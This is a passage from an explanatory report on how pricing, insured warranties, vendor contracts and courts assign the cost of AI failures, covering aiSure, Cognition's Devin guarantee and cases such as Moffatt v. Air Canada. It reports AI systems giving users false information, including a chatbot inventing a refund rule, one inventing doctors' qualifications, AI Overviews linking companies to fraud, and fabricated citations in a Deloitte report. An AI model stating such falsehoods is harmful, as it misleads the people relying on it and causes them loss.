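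It is harder to test whether this pricing leads companies to improve their agents. In August 2024 Zendesk moved new accounts to outcome-based pricing at once, but many accounts that had used its older bots moved only when their contracts came up for renewal. Researchers could compare the two groups' repeat contacts during the changeover. However, Zendesk's improvements to the agent would probably have reached both groups at the same time, so the comparison would mainly show whether deployers set up their agents differently. In April 2026 HubSpot switched from charging $1 for every conversation its agent handled to $0.50 for each one it resolved. Researchers could check whether the agent improved afterwards, but any improvement would be hard to attribute to the pricing, because AI models were improving quickly that year anyway and HubSpot has no group of customers who kept the old price.

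## Insured performance warranties for AI systems

A vendor that charges per resolved conversation loses at most its fee when the AI fails. It could also promise to pay part of the customer's loss. But many AI vendors are young, and a customer may doubt that the vendor could pay after a bad year. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has backed such promises since 2018 and now sells this cover as aiSure. The vendor pays a premium, and Munich Re covers what the vendor owes its customers if the AI performs worse than promised.

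### How the guarantee works

The vendor and its customer choose a measure they can later check against real events. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re, gives three examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A vendor might promise that a valuation model will come within 10% of a property's sale price, that a factory inspection system will find 95% of defects, or that a fraud detector will catch 98% of fraudulent transactions.

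Munich Re then examines how the vendor built the model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor monitoring. Next, it uses records of the model's past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. The average error rate is not enough for this, because a model that misses 2% of fraud every month is easier to insure than one that misses none for eleven months and 24% in the twelfth, although both average 2%. *Insuring AI*, by the Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel, lists stress tests and variation over time and between subsets of the data among the things the company reviews.

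The insurer writes the agreed threshold into the policy and pays if later results miss it. Prosiegel says Munich Re insures errors above the expected rate, so the customer still bears the cost of ordinary errors. Munich Re does not require anyone to be legally liable, so the customer doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless.

### A fraud detector with a 2% threshold

The terms of individual policies are private, so this example uses invented numbers. A vendor sells a fraud detector to an online shop that faces 10,000 fraudulent purchases a year, worth $200 each on average. The vendor promises to miss no more than 2% of them. One percentage point is 100 purchases, or $20,000, so the contract pays $20,000 for each point above 2%. From past data, the insurer estimates these chances for next year:

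| Share of fraud missed | Chance | Points above threshold | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 0 | $0 |
| 2% | 50% | 0 | $0 |
| 3% | 15% | 1 | $20,000 |
| 6% | 5% | 4 | $80,000 |

The average payout is $7,000 a year (15% of $20,000 plus 5% of $80,000), and the insurer might charge $10,000 to also cover its costs and profit. If the vendor promised to miss no more than 1%, the average payout would triple to $21,000. In the worst year, the shop loses $120,000 to missed fraud and receives $80,000.

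Small customers are harder to cover this way. If a shop has 500 fraudulent purchases a year, a detector with a true miss rate of 2% would miss ten of them on average, but chance alone would make it miss 11 or more in about four years out of ten. Chance had a similar effect on Medicare's infection penalties.

The vendor could also game this promise by blocking more purchases. Suppose the shop has 990,000 genuine purchases a year and the detector wrongly blocks 0.5% of them. If the vendor made the detector stricter and that share rose to 2%, the detector would catch more fraud but block another 14,850 genuine purchases. The guarantee needs a second threshold for wrongly blocked purchases, or the shop may lose more from them than from the fraud.

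Failures are easier to detect with this measure than with assumed resolutions in customer service. When a detector misses a fraud, the owner of the stolen card usually complains, so the failure shows up in the shop's records whether or not the vendor admits it. The value of d in the gain-per-failure formula is therefore close to 1.

### Guarantees on the market

Barker uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers offer as security for loans. It promises to pay lenders the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise, according to Munich Re's *aiSure*. If Barker valued a watch at $50,000 and the lender could sell it for only $42,000, a warranty covering the whole difference would pay $8,000. The payout can be calculated from the sale price, but someone has to check that the lender didn't sell for too little.

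Munich Re's cover makes AI vendors more credible, and the company advertises it as a way to close sales faster. It suggests that a buyer can skip a long trial of the product if the outcome is insured. Skipping the trial saves money when the insurer's tests are at least as good as the trial would have been. But an insurer tests to estimate how much it will have to pay, and a buyer's trial might also find problems the policy doesn't cover, such as wrongly blocked purchases.

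In February 2026, Mosaic and Munich Re introduced a version for AI vendors with a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Mosaic sells and underwrites the policies, and Munich Re contributes technical expertise. The policies cover wrong outputs, while outages, data breaches and careless deployment are left to the vendor's other insurance.

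### When the data change

Past performance predicts future performance only if conditions stay similar. Prosiegel distinguishes two ways they can change. In covariate shift, the model receives a different mix of cases. In concept drift, cases that look the same now have a different correct answer, as when fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary shoppers.

Suppose the fraud detector misses 1% of domestic fraud and 8% of foreign fraud. When a tenth of the shop's fraud comes from abroad, the overall miss rate is 1.7%, which is within the promised limit. The shop then starts advertising in other countries, and the foreign share rises to 40%. The same model now misses 3.8% of all fraud, and the contract pays $36,000.

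The vendor could reasonably object to paying, since the model hasn't changed and the shop chose to expand. Yet the shop bought the guarantee because it couldn't tell how the model would cope with new conditions. Some policies cover this risk. Munich Re's policy for MKIII, whose model helps American credit unions decide on loans, covers losses from data drift and changes in borrowers' behaviour. Where the customer controls the change, a contract can require notice before a large one, much as a car warranty may require regular servicing.

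AI agents are harder to insure on past data than systems like fraud detectors. A fraud detector makes thousands of similar predictions, most of which are soon proved right or wrong. An agent does many kinds of work, and its vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers therefore can't rely on past claims or a single test at the start of the policy.

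The report's lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist firm that sells standalone AI policies. The report recommends that insurers audit a company's safeguards, test its agents repeatedly, including by trying to make them fail, and use the results to set the premium. It also suggests paying claims only if the policyholder has kept up its safeguards. Armilla, another specialist, launched its cover in 2025, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, and requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Repeated testing should catch drift sooner than an annual review, but both approaches depend on the tests resembling the customer's real work.

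### Cognition marks its own work

Cognition backs its productivity guarantee for Devin without an insurer. In *AI should earn its keep*, its chief executive, Wu (2026), promises that if Devin delivers less engineering value than a business customer pays for, Cognition will make up the difference in usage credits, up to $10 million. The offer is for large customers that meet the requirements in Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee*.

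Cognition's own AI agent reads the record of each completed Devin session, judges whether the output was useful and estimates how many hours a human engineer would have needed. Near the end of the annual contract, Cognition converts the hours into dollars at a standard rate and compares the total with the customer's spending. If a customer has spent $2 million and the agent counts 18,000 useful hours, the work is worth $1.8 million at $100 an hour, and the customer receives $200,000 in credits. At $120 an hour, it is worth $2.16 million and the customer receives nothing.

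Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) explains how the company checked the estimator. Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 sessions would have taken them without Devin, used 25 of the sessions to develop the estimator and tested it on the other 233. About half of the estimates were within a factor of two of the user's answer. Errors in both directions partly cancel over thousands of sessions, but the users' total was 1.4 times the estimator's, so the estimator seems to undercount. An undercount makes a payout more likely, which counts in Cognition's favour. But the users were estimating from memory, and those interviewed knew they were talking to Cognition.

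The more serious problem is that faulty work can count as useful. If Devin proposes code changes in a session and the customer merges none of them, Cognition counts no hours. But the company acknowledges that its estimator does not subtract hours for bugs found after merging. Under the published method, if Devin later fixes its own bug in a new session and the customer merges the fix, those hours count too. A faulty change could therefore add more to Devin's measured productivity than a sound one.

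The guarantee also gives Cognition little reason to prevent one more failure at a customer that is already getting good value. If the work is estimated at $4 million against $2 million of spending, Cognition would owe nothing even if a quarter of that work were worthless. Similarly, hospitals with below-average readmissions face no penalty for one more readmission.

Credits are also cheaper for Cognition than cash. If Cognition spends half the price of usage on computing, $200,000 in credits costs it $100,000, and the credits are worth little to a customer that wants to stop using Devin. An aiSure payout can compensate the customer for losses, and the result usually depends on something outside the vendor's control, such as a sale price. But Cognition's guarantee covers something that is hard to insure, because the time an engineer saves has no sale price.

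### Who bears the cost once the vendor is insured

A vendor that insures its performance warranty passes most of the cost of breaching it to the insurer, which creates the same moral hazard for the vendor that a full warranty creates for a buyer.

Suppose the fraud-detection vendor could spend $2,000 a year on monitoring that would cut the miss rate in the worst outcome from 6% to 3%. That outcome has a 5% chance, and its payout would drop by $60,000, so the monitoring would save $3,000 a year on average and is worth buying. The table shows whether the vendor would buy it.

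| Arrangement | Vendor's average saving | Buys monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $3,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Vendor pays the first $20,000 of any payout | $0 | No |
| Vendor pays half of any payout | $1,500 | No |
| Insurer cuts the premium by $3,000 for monitoring | $3,000 | Yes |

The third row shows a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurance starts. It gives the vendor a reason to avoid crossing the threshold. But once the miss rate reaches 3%, the vendor has paid its $20,000, and a rise to 6% costs it nothing more. Under the fourth arrangement, coinsurance, the vendor bears a share of each payout, and that share would have to exceed two-thirds for the monitoring to pay for itself.

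In this example, a premium tied to safety gives the vendor the strongest reason to prevent failures, provided the insurer can tell whether the vendor is monitoring. Munich Re says the model's quality and stability determine the premium. If the insurer in the example put the chance of the worst year at 10% instead of 5%, and lowered the chance of a year with no payout by the same amount, the average payout would rise from $7,000 to $11,000. The vendor would see that difference in its quote. Once the policy starts, the vendor has less reason to be careful until renewal.

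Using an economic model, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that full insurance weakens a vendor's investment in safety, because the vendor bears none of the loss, and that coinsurance reduces both moral hazard and expected claims.

Insurance can also make a vendor more careful. A company that has $100,000 and has promised customers $5 million can lose only $100,000, so it has little reason to worry about larger losses. An insurer that would have to pay the $5 million does have a reason to worry, and can refuse cover or charge more until the vendor improves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the result a net regulatory effect when the insurer's influence outweighs the moral hazard. He expects less of it for small risks and for products that harm their own buyers, because competition and liability already encourage care there. Most AI performance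 warranties cover that kind of risk. Trout works for AIUC, which gives his doubts about this part of the market some extra weight.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that verified work could be sold with liability attached. In the earlier checkout example, a fault cost the shop $500. Suppose the seller can cut the chance of a fault from 5% to 1% by spending $12 to check each page. If the seller is liable for the shop's loss, the check saves the seller $20 a page on average, so it is worth doing. If the seller only has to refund a $2.60 fee, the check saves about ten cents. Full insurance at a fixed price would also leave the seller with little financial reason to check, unless the insurer made the check a condition of cover.

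### Whether cyber insurance reduced losses

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the most similar market with a long record. Its early policies already used the tools described above. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes deductibles, premiums based on the policyholder's security, and exclusions for companies that failed to back up their files.

Several studies link particular precautions to fewer losses. *A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024) found that the two most effective measures were reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers and installing software fixes quickly. It also linked moving to cloud email with fewer insurance claims. Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident, according to the insurance broker Marsh (cited in Recamara, *Incident response planning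 linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*), but these companies are probably better run in other ways too.

None of these results shows that insurers caused the improvement. To show that, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without an insurer's requirements, as Medicare's lottery made possible for joint replacements. Geneva Association (2026), a research body funded by insurers, says the evidence suggests that cyber insurers do influence their clients' security. Its finding that 92% of reported losses fell within the cover concerns whether insurers pay, not whether they improve security.

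Trout and colleagues are more critical, although they too want the market to grow. They argue that when insurers compete hard for customers, underwriters lose the power to insist on precautions, and that this delayed the spread of multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity at login) before the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021. They also report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach. Because companies bear the rest, they still have plenty of reason to be careful. Even if moral hazard in cyber insurance is mild, it could therefore be worse under an AI warranty that covers most of the loss.

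Their best example comes from medicine. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began pooling their claims to find out what was going wrong, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Drugs and equipment also improved over that period, so insurance can't account for the whole tenfold fall. Still, the insurers had both a financial reason to prevent failures and the claims records to learn what caused them.

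### Insurers that refuse to cover AI

Most companies rely on general insurance rather than a special AI policy, and some insurers are now excluding AI from that insurance. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Carrier Management (2026) describes a narrower one for injury and property damage caused by products and completed work, which matters most to vendors.

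RAND, an American research institute, examined insurers' filings with state regulators in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 16 September 2026. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson sorted insurers into three groups: those that exclude AI, those that cover it explicitly, and the largest group, which doesn't address it. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers have adopted ISO's AI exclusions. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion, which removes coverage under some specialist policies for almost any use of AI and even for a company's statements about it.

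A silent policy, which neither expressly covers nor excludes AI, may well pay for an AI failure, but the customer and insurer are likely to argue about it. It is also the worst arrangement for safety, because the insurer hasn't asked about the AI, so a careful company pays the same premium as a careless one and both may be covered. An exclusion at least returns the cost to the company that caused the failure, though the victim bears the loss if that company can't afford to pay.

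*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), published by the think tank CSIS, proposes four policy interventions to help the United States develop an AI insurance market that speeds up adoption. But adoption and safety are separate goals. A subsidy or a loose insurance requirement could increase the use of AI without making vendors more careful, whereas requiring systems to be tested before they are insured could increase both use and care.

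The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think worries about insurability are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect explicit cover to grow as cyber insurance did. They call cyber insurance a thriving business at $16.6 billion a year in the United States. Trout and colleagues estimate the market at about $16 billion worldwide and consider it stunted because it covers at most a tenth of the economy's cyber losses.

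AI failures may also be harder to insure than cyber losses because so many products depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 100 vendors, each with a 5% chance of an $80,000 payout. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer pays about $400,000 in an average year and very rarely more than $1 million. If all 100 use the same model and fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer pays $8 million in about one year out of twenty. They therefore suggest excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This would protect the insurer, but the vendor would have to recover the money from the model's maker.

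Liability insurance also covers only harm that someone can sue over. In the databases RAND examined, 84% of 713 public incidents involving generative AI concerned misinformation and deepfakes, while 60% of 249 lawsuits concerned copyright or the way developers trained their models. If victims of a certain kind of AI failure rarely sue, a liability insurer has little reason to charge for that risk, and the vendor has little reason to prevent the failure.

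## Chatbot errors, courts and vendor contracts

Jake Moffatt sued Air Canada for a few hundred Canadian dollars over its chatbot's mistake. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. They asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt paid full price in both directions and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused because it does not give the discount after a trip.

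The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a $200 coupon but not the refund.

### The tribunal's reasoning

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treats the customer's claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the seller owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them wrong information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

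Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, or to check one against the other. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

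Negligence normally depends on what the company did to prevent the error. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, so he had no evidence of testing or monitoring to assess. On that reasoning, a company whose chatbot gives a wrong answer will probably lose unless it shows what precautions it took.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour. Its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

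Air Canada charged Moffatt $616 more, before tax, than two bereavement fares would have cost. At $812 per successful claim, the airline would lose money on the error only if more than about three in four passengers who received this answer claimed and won. If half did, it would gain an average of $210 per affected passenger. Moffatt had to send emails for months and then wait for a ruling that came 15 months after the flight, so the real share is probably much lower than three in four. This calculation leaves out staff time and bad publicity, which may have cost Air Canada more than the award.

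### Rulings in 2026

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Its chatbot had told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither of them held. A consumer organisation had sued under the law against misleading commercial practices. In its judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer advice body, the court addressed several defences that other companies are likely to try.

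The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had built it using only the company's own web pages, which contained nothing false about the two doctors. The judges answered that the company controlled the chatbot, because it had easily corrected the problem after a complaint. It had added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The judges thought the company should have foreseen the question and could have taken these steps before launch. They also held it responsible for its contractor's work. They answered the argument that people know chatbots make mistakes by saying that many people trust machines more than humans, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it.

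The immediate cost was small. The company had to pay €260 for the warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case. If it culpably repeats the false claims, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time. The threat of a fine gives it a strong reason to prevent this particular error, but little additional reason to look for others. By blocking the word "specialist", the filter may also stop the chatbot from telling customers about the doctors, past or present, whom the company had advertised as specialists.

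Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, expects Swiss courts to reach a similar conclusion. Marian Klingebiel of the law firm Unverzagt, who summarized the judgment, thinks the principle could extend to wrong information about prices or delivery. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling may not stand.

A regional court in Munich ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishing companies to subscription traps and fraud by confusing them with other businesses that were shady. German law protects search engines from direct liability for only listing other people's pages, but the judges held that this protection didn't apply because the summary evaluated the sources and made new statements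 in its own words. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) dates the decision to 28 May and describes it as an interim injunction. Google has to stop spreading the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs, and has said it will appeal.

Google was both vendor and deployer in this case, so it had no supplier to blame. The victims were third parties with no contract to rely on. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that they told Google about the errors in a lawyer's letter and an email on 2 February 2026, then filled in its online form. According to the judgment, Google could have checked the summary against its own sources but did not, even after these complaints.

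A court in Hangzhou, China, ruled for the developer of a chatbot that had given a user named Liang wrong information about admissions and promised 100,000 yuan if the information turned out to be wrong. Liang had sued for 9,999 yuan. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, the judges reasoned that an AI lacks legal capacity, so its output cannot be a binding offer.

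*Moffatt* does not conflict with this, because Rivers did not treat the chatbot's answer as a contract. He held the airline responsible for carelessly misinforming its customer about its fares. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* suggests a third route, a rule of agency law called apparent authority. A promise can bind a company if the company led customers to believe that its representative could make it, whatever instructions the representative had. This rule could cover a refund offered by an airline's official support chatbot. It would probably not have helped Liang, since few people would reasonably believe that a chatbot could give away 100,000 yuan.

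Publicity sometimes gets a company to honor its chatbot's offer without a court case. A BMW dealer in Toronto backed out after its chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a used car, then reinstated the offer when CBC News called, according to The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay $5,000 extra for used X3*. The dealer said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the amount the customer owed on the car for the dealer's price.

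*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, compares the Hamm and Air Canada cases and reports no similar American ruling as of June 2026. It suggests that courts may be starting to hold companies strictly liable, in effect, for what their website chatbots tell customers, but notes that neither case involved a major incident or a high-level court. The evidence so far is a handful of small cases, two of which are open to appeal.

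### What vendors' standard terms leave to the deployer

The clinic in the Hamm case was held responsible for a chatbot that another company built. A deployer in that position may be able to recover money from the vendor, depending on their contract. A warranty disclaimer removes promises about quality, and a liability cap limits what the vendor will pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if a third party sues. Audit rights let the customer inspect the vendor's records or tests, which it may need to prove that the vendor caused the failure.

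Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as posted online in November 2026, provide the model and its answers "as is". Anthropic does not promise that they are "accurate, complete or error-free", and the customer has to judge whether each use needs human review. Anthropic's liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes the customer's lost profits, revenue and goodwill.

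A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement similarly makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation, but not that the content will be accurate or "that defects will be corrected". It caps its liability at 12 months of payments, except in cases such as gross negligence. Once a year, customers can request a report on an independent audit of OpenAI's security controls, but that report would not help an airline find out why a model had invented a refund rule.

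Both companies promise to defend customers against claims that the model infringes someone's intellectual property, and the cap does not apply to that promise. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend it to claims about its models' output. A vendor has good reason to cover this risk, because it chose the training data and its customers can't inspect them. Customers also can't see why a model makes things up, but neither vendor's standard terms include an equivalent promise for wrong answers.

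Vendor contracts can also require the deployer to indemnify the vendor. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer covers OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over an application the customer built. If a passenger misled by an airline's chatbot sued OpenAI instead of the airline and won, the airline could have to pay the damages and OpenAI's legal fees. The agreement's liability cap does not limit this obligation, although it does mean OpenAI would owe the airline at most a year's fees for the same wrong answer.

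Anthropic also requires its customers to warn their users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. It isn't clear how much such a warning would protect a deployer. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check an airline's answers, and the Hamm judges rejected the argument that the public already knows to check. The Munich judges noted that readers of the AI Overview had no sign that it might be unreliable, so a clear warning might have helped Google.

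### How much a cap leaves with the deployer

In this invented example, an airline pays a software company $60,000 a year for a chatbot, and the software company pays $12,000 of that to the maker of the underlying model. The chatbot misstates a refund rule for several months, and 1,000 passengers each win $812, as Moffatt did. Both contracts limit the seller's liability to one year's fees unless the table gives another figure.

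| Outcome under the contracts | Model maker pays | Chatbot vendor pays | Airline pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As is" clause defeats the airline's claim | $0 | $0 | $812,000 |
| Airline proves a breach, and the standard cap applies | $12,000 | $48,000 | $752,000 |
| Airline has negotiated a cap of five times the annual fee | $12,000 | $288,000 | $512,000 |
| Vendor has promised to cover wrong answers without limit | $12,000 | $800,000 | $0 |

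In the second row, the airline bears 93% of the loss and the model maker 1.5%. The airline's share could be even higher, because the contracts also exclude indirect losses and the vendor could argue that the payments to passengers were indirect and that it owes nothing. In the last row, a young vendor without insurance might go bankrupt before it paid $800,000, and the airline's own general insurance may exclude AI failures.

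A cap based on past fees is lowest when a customer has just started and the chatbot is least tested. If this chatbot failed in its third week, the airline would have paid only about $3,500 in fees. The cap also falls with prices, so a customer that pays less for the same use after Anthropic's November price cut can recover less if the model fails.

The cap on a vendor's liability depends on the price of the work, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do. A birthday poem and a summary of a patient's allergies can use the same number of tokens, and the vendor's maximum liability is then the same for both.

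### Deloitte's refund

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte repaid part of its fee to the Australian government over a report that contained AI-made errors. The employment department had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service, and agreed to give up the final instalment of its fee.

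Deloitte, the deployer, refunded part of its fee to its customer, the government. Like a support chatbot vendor that forgoes $0.99 for a failed conversation, it gave up no more than it had charged. Even a partial refund is more than most buyers of AI-assisted work get. The government was a large customer that could award or withhold future contracts, and the errors were public and easy to prove, since anyone could search for the cited papers and find that they didn't exist. A mistake in the analysis would have been much harder to prove. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

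Deloitte has not reported recovering any of the money from Microsoft or OpenAI. Under terms like those above, its claim would have been weak because the customer is responsible for checking the output. That seems fair in this case, since checking whether a cited paper exists takes a few minutes and the government was paying Deloitte for its expertise.

### Hospitals and their software

In health care, it is often a doctor who relies on the software and a patient who never chose it who is harmed by its mistakes. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviews 803 American court cases and studies 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The sample is small and few of the cases involved modern AI, but the decisions help to explain why hospitals and clinicians are usually held responsible for a tool's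 errors.

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, doctors used a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the doctors should have questioned the result. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the program's licence, which the family had never signed, gave doctors the final decision.

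Patients who sue a developer must usually identify a specific design fault, not just show that the software gave a wrong result. The developer has the records of how it built and tested the model, and even with those records the patient's lawyers may be unable to work out why the model failed. In the gain-per-failure formula, d is therefore much lower for the vendor than for the hospital.

In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court let a patient's claim against a software maker over a defective interface go ahead. Cerner's ordering software presented its options in a way that led doctors to believe they had scheduled something for the patient when they had not. An expert could examine the screen, compare it with a better design and explain the fault to a jury. When a neural network misses a tumour in one scan out of 200, there is no equivalent screen to examine.

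According to Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Stanford law professor Mello thinks a poor model nobody can explain may lead to fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. Tools that keep a person in the loop may also be more likely to leave the hospital or doctor liable. If this is right, a vendor can lower its legal costs by making its model harder to explain and requiring a doctor's final approval, neither of which necessarily makes patients safer. A doctor may well catch errors when there is time to check the result, but one who must approve 80 scans in a morning mainly takes on responsibility for them.

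Hospitals cause some of these failures themselves. Mello and Guha describe a claim that a hospital harmed patients by not updating the software on a surgical microscope, and a death from morphine after someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly. They recommend contracts that make the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for misuse or poor deployment. They also advise hospitals to require information about how the developer validated the model and how to audit it. In early 2024 they thought hospitals could get such terms because many AI developers were competing for their business and data, though small clinics have less bargaining power.

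### Who is in a position to prevent the error

The vendors' terms are easier to defend than the table suggests. A deployer decides whether to use a chatbot for opening hours or for medical advice, and it knows its own refund rules and how much a mistake would cost. It can add filters or send hard questions to staff. The model's maker usually sees none of this. If it had to pay for every wrong answer, it would have to charge low-risk customers, such as someone writing a birthday poem, for the risks of high-risk ones, such as hospitals, or refuse to serve the high-risk ones. Anthropic's terms call the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain", and without them the price would be higher.

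However, a deployer can only work around a model's faults. The clinic in the Hamm case supplied accurate text, and the chatbot still invented a qualification. The clinic's filter prevents one kind of invention on one website, and every other business using the same model has to discover the problem itself.

Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same model and each loses $5,000 a year to invented answers. Each would gain by buying a filter that costs $2,000 a year and halves the loss, and together they would spend $2 million to save $2.5 million. If the model's maker could achieve the same reduction for $1 million a year, it would be better for the maker to do it. But under its standard terms the maker bears almost none of the loss, so it would pay for the improvement only if that brought in at least $1,000 a year in extra profit per customer. Customers should be willing to pay that much, since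 the better model would save each of them $2,500 a year, but only if they can tell that it is better before they buy it.

The standard terms put nearly all of the loss on the deployer. But making the vendor pay for everything would leave the deployer with little reason to supervise the tool, as a full warranty does in Cooper and Ross's model. Dividing responsibility by cause, as Mello and Guha suggest, works when one side is clearly at fault. It is harder when a model invents an answer that a simple filter would have blocked, as in the Hamm case, because both sides could have prevented the error.

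The form of the limit matters as well as its size. In the airline example, a $60,000 cap makes the chatbot vendor pay for the first 74 passengers and nothing for the other 926, so after reaching the cap it has no contractual reason to fix the problem quickly. If the vendor instead paid 10% of every loss, it would owe $81,200, not much more than the cap, but each additional passenger would cost it $81 until it fixed the problem. A very large failure would then cost the vendor far more than under the cap, so a small company would still need an upper limit or insurance.

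## Product liability and strict liability for AI developers

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. If an AI agent damages the website of a business that has no contract with the agent's vendor, accident law decides who pays. Product liability falls between negligence, under which a company pays only if it was careless, and strict liability, under which it pays even if it was careful. Under product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless.

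### How each rule affects care

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares the incentives that the two rules create. Suppose an AI agent does jobs on the internet, and a job that goes wrong causes $10,000 of damage to an outsider. The more the vendor spends on testing, the less often this happens.

| Testing per job | Chance of damage | Average damage per job | Testing plus damage | Vendor's cost under negligence | Vendor's cost under strict liability |
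|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $20 | 0.4% | $40 | $60 | $20 | $60 |
| $50 | 0.2% | $20 | $70 | $50 | $70 |

Total cost is lowest when the vendor spends $20, so a court that sets the standard correctly will find the vendor negligent if it spends less. The vendor therefore spends $20 under either negligence or strict liability. Without any liability, it would spend nothing.

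The rules differ in who bears the $40 of average damage that remains. Under negligence, the careful vendor owes nothing for it, so competition lowers the price of a job until it covers the testing but not the damage. Leaving other costs aside, a customer who would pay $45 for the job buys it, even though its total cost, including the damage, is $60. Under strict liability, the price includes the damage, and that customer doesn't buy. In Shavell's example, taxi companies that drive carefully and owe pedestrians nothing charge too little and carry too many passengers.

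Courts also need less information to apply strict liability than to apply negligence. Under negligence, judges have to work out how much testing was worthwhile and how much the company did, and they will miss any precaution they can't observe. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. In an AI company, it might be how long researchers spent investigating odd behaviour during training. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only the harm and who caused it, and the company decides which precautions are worth taking.

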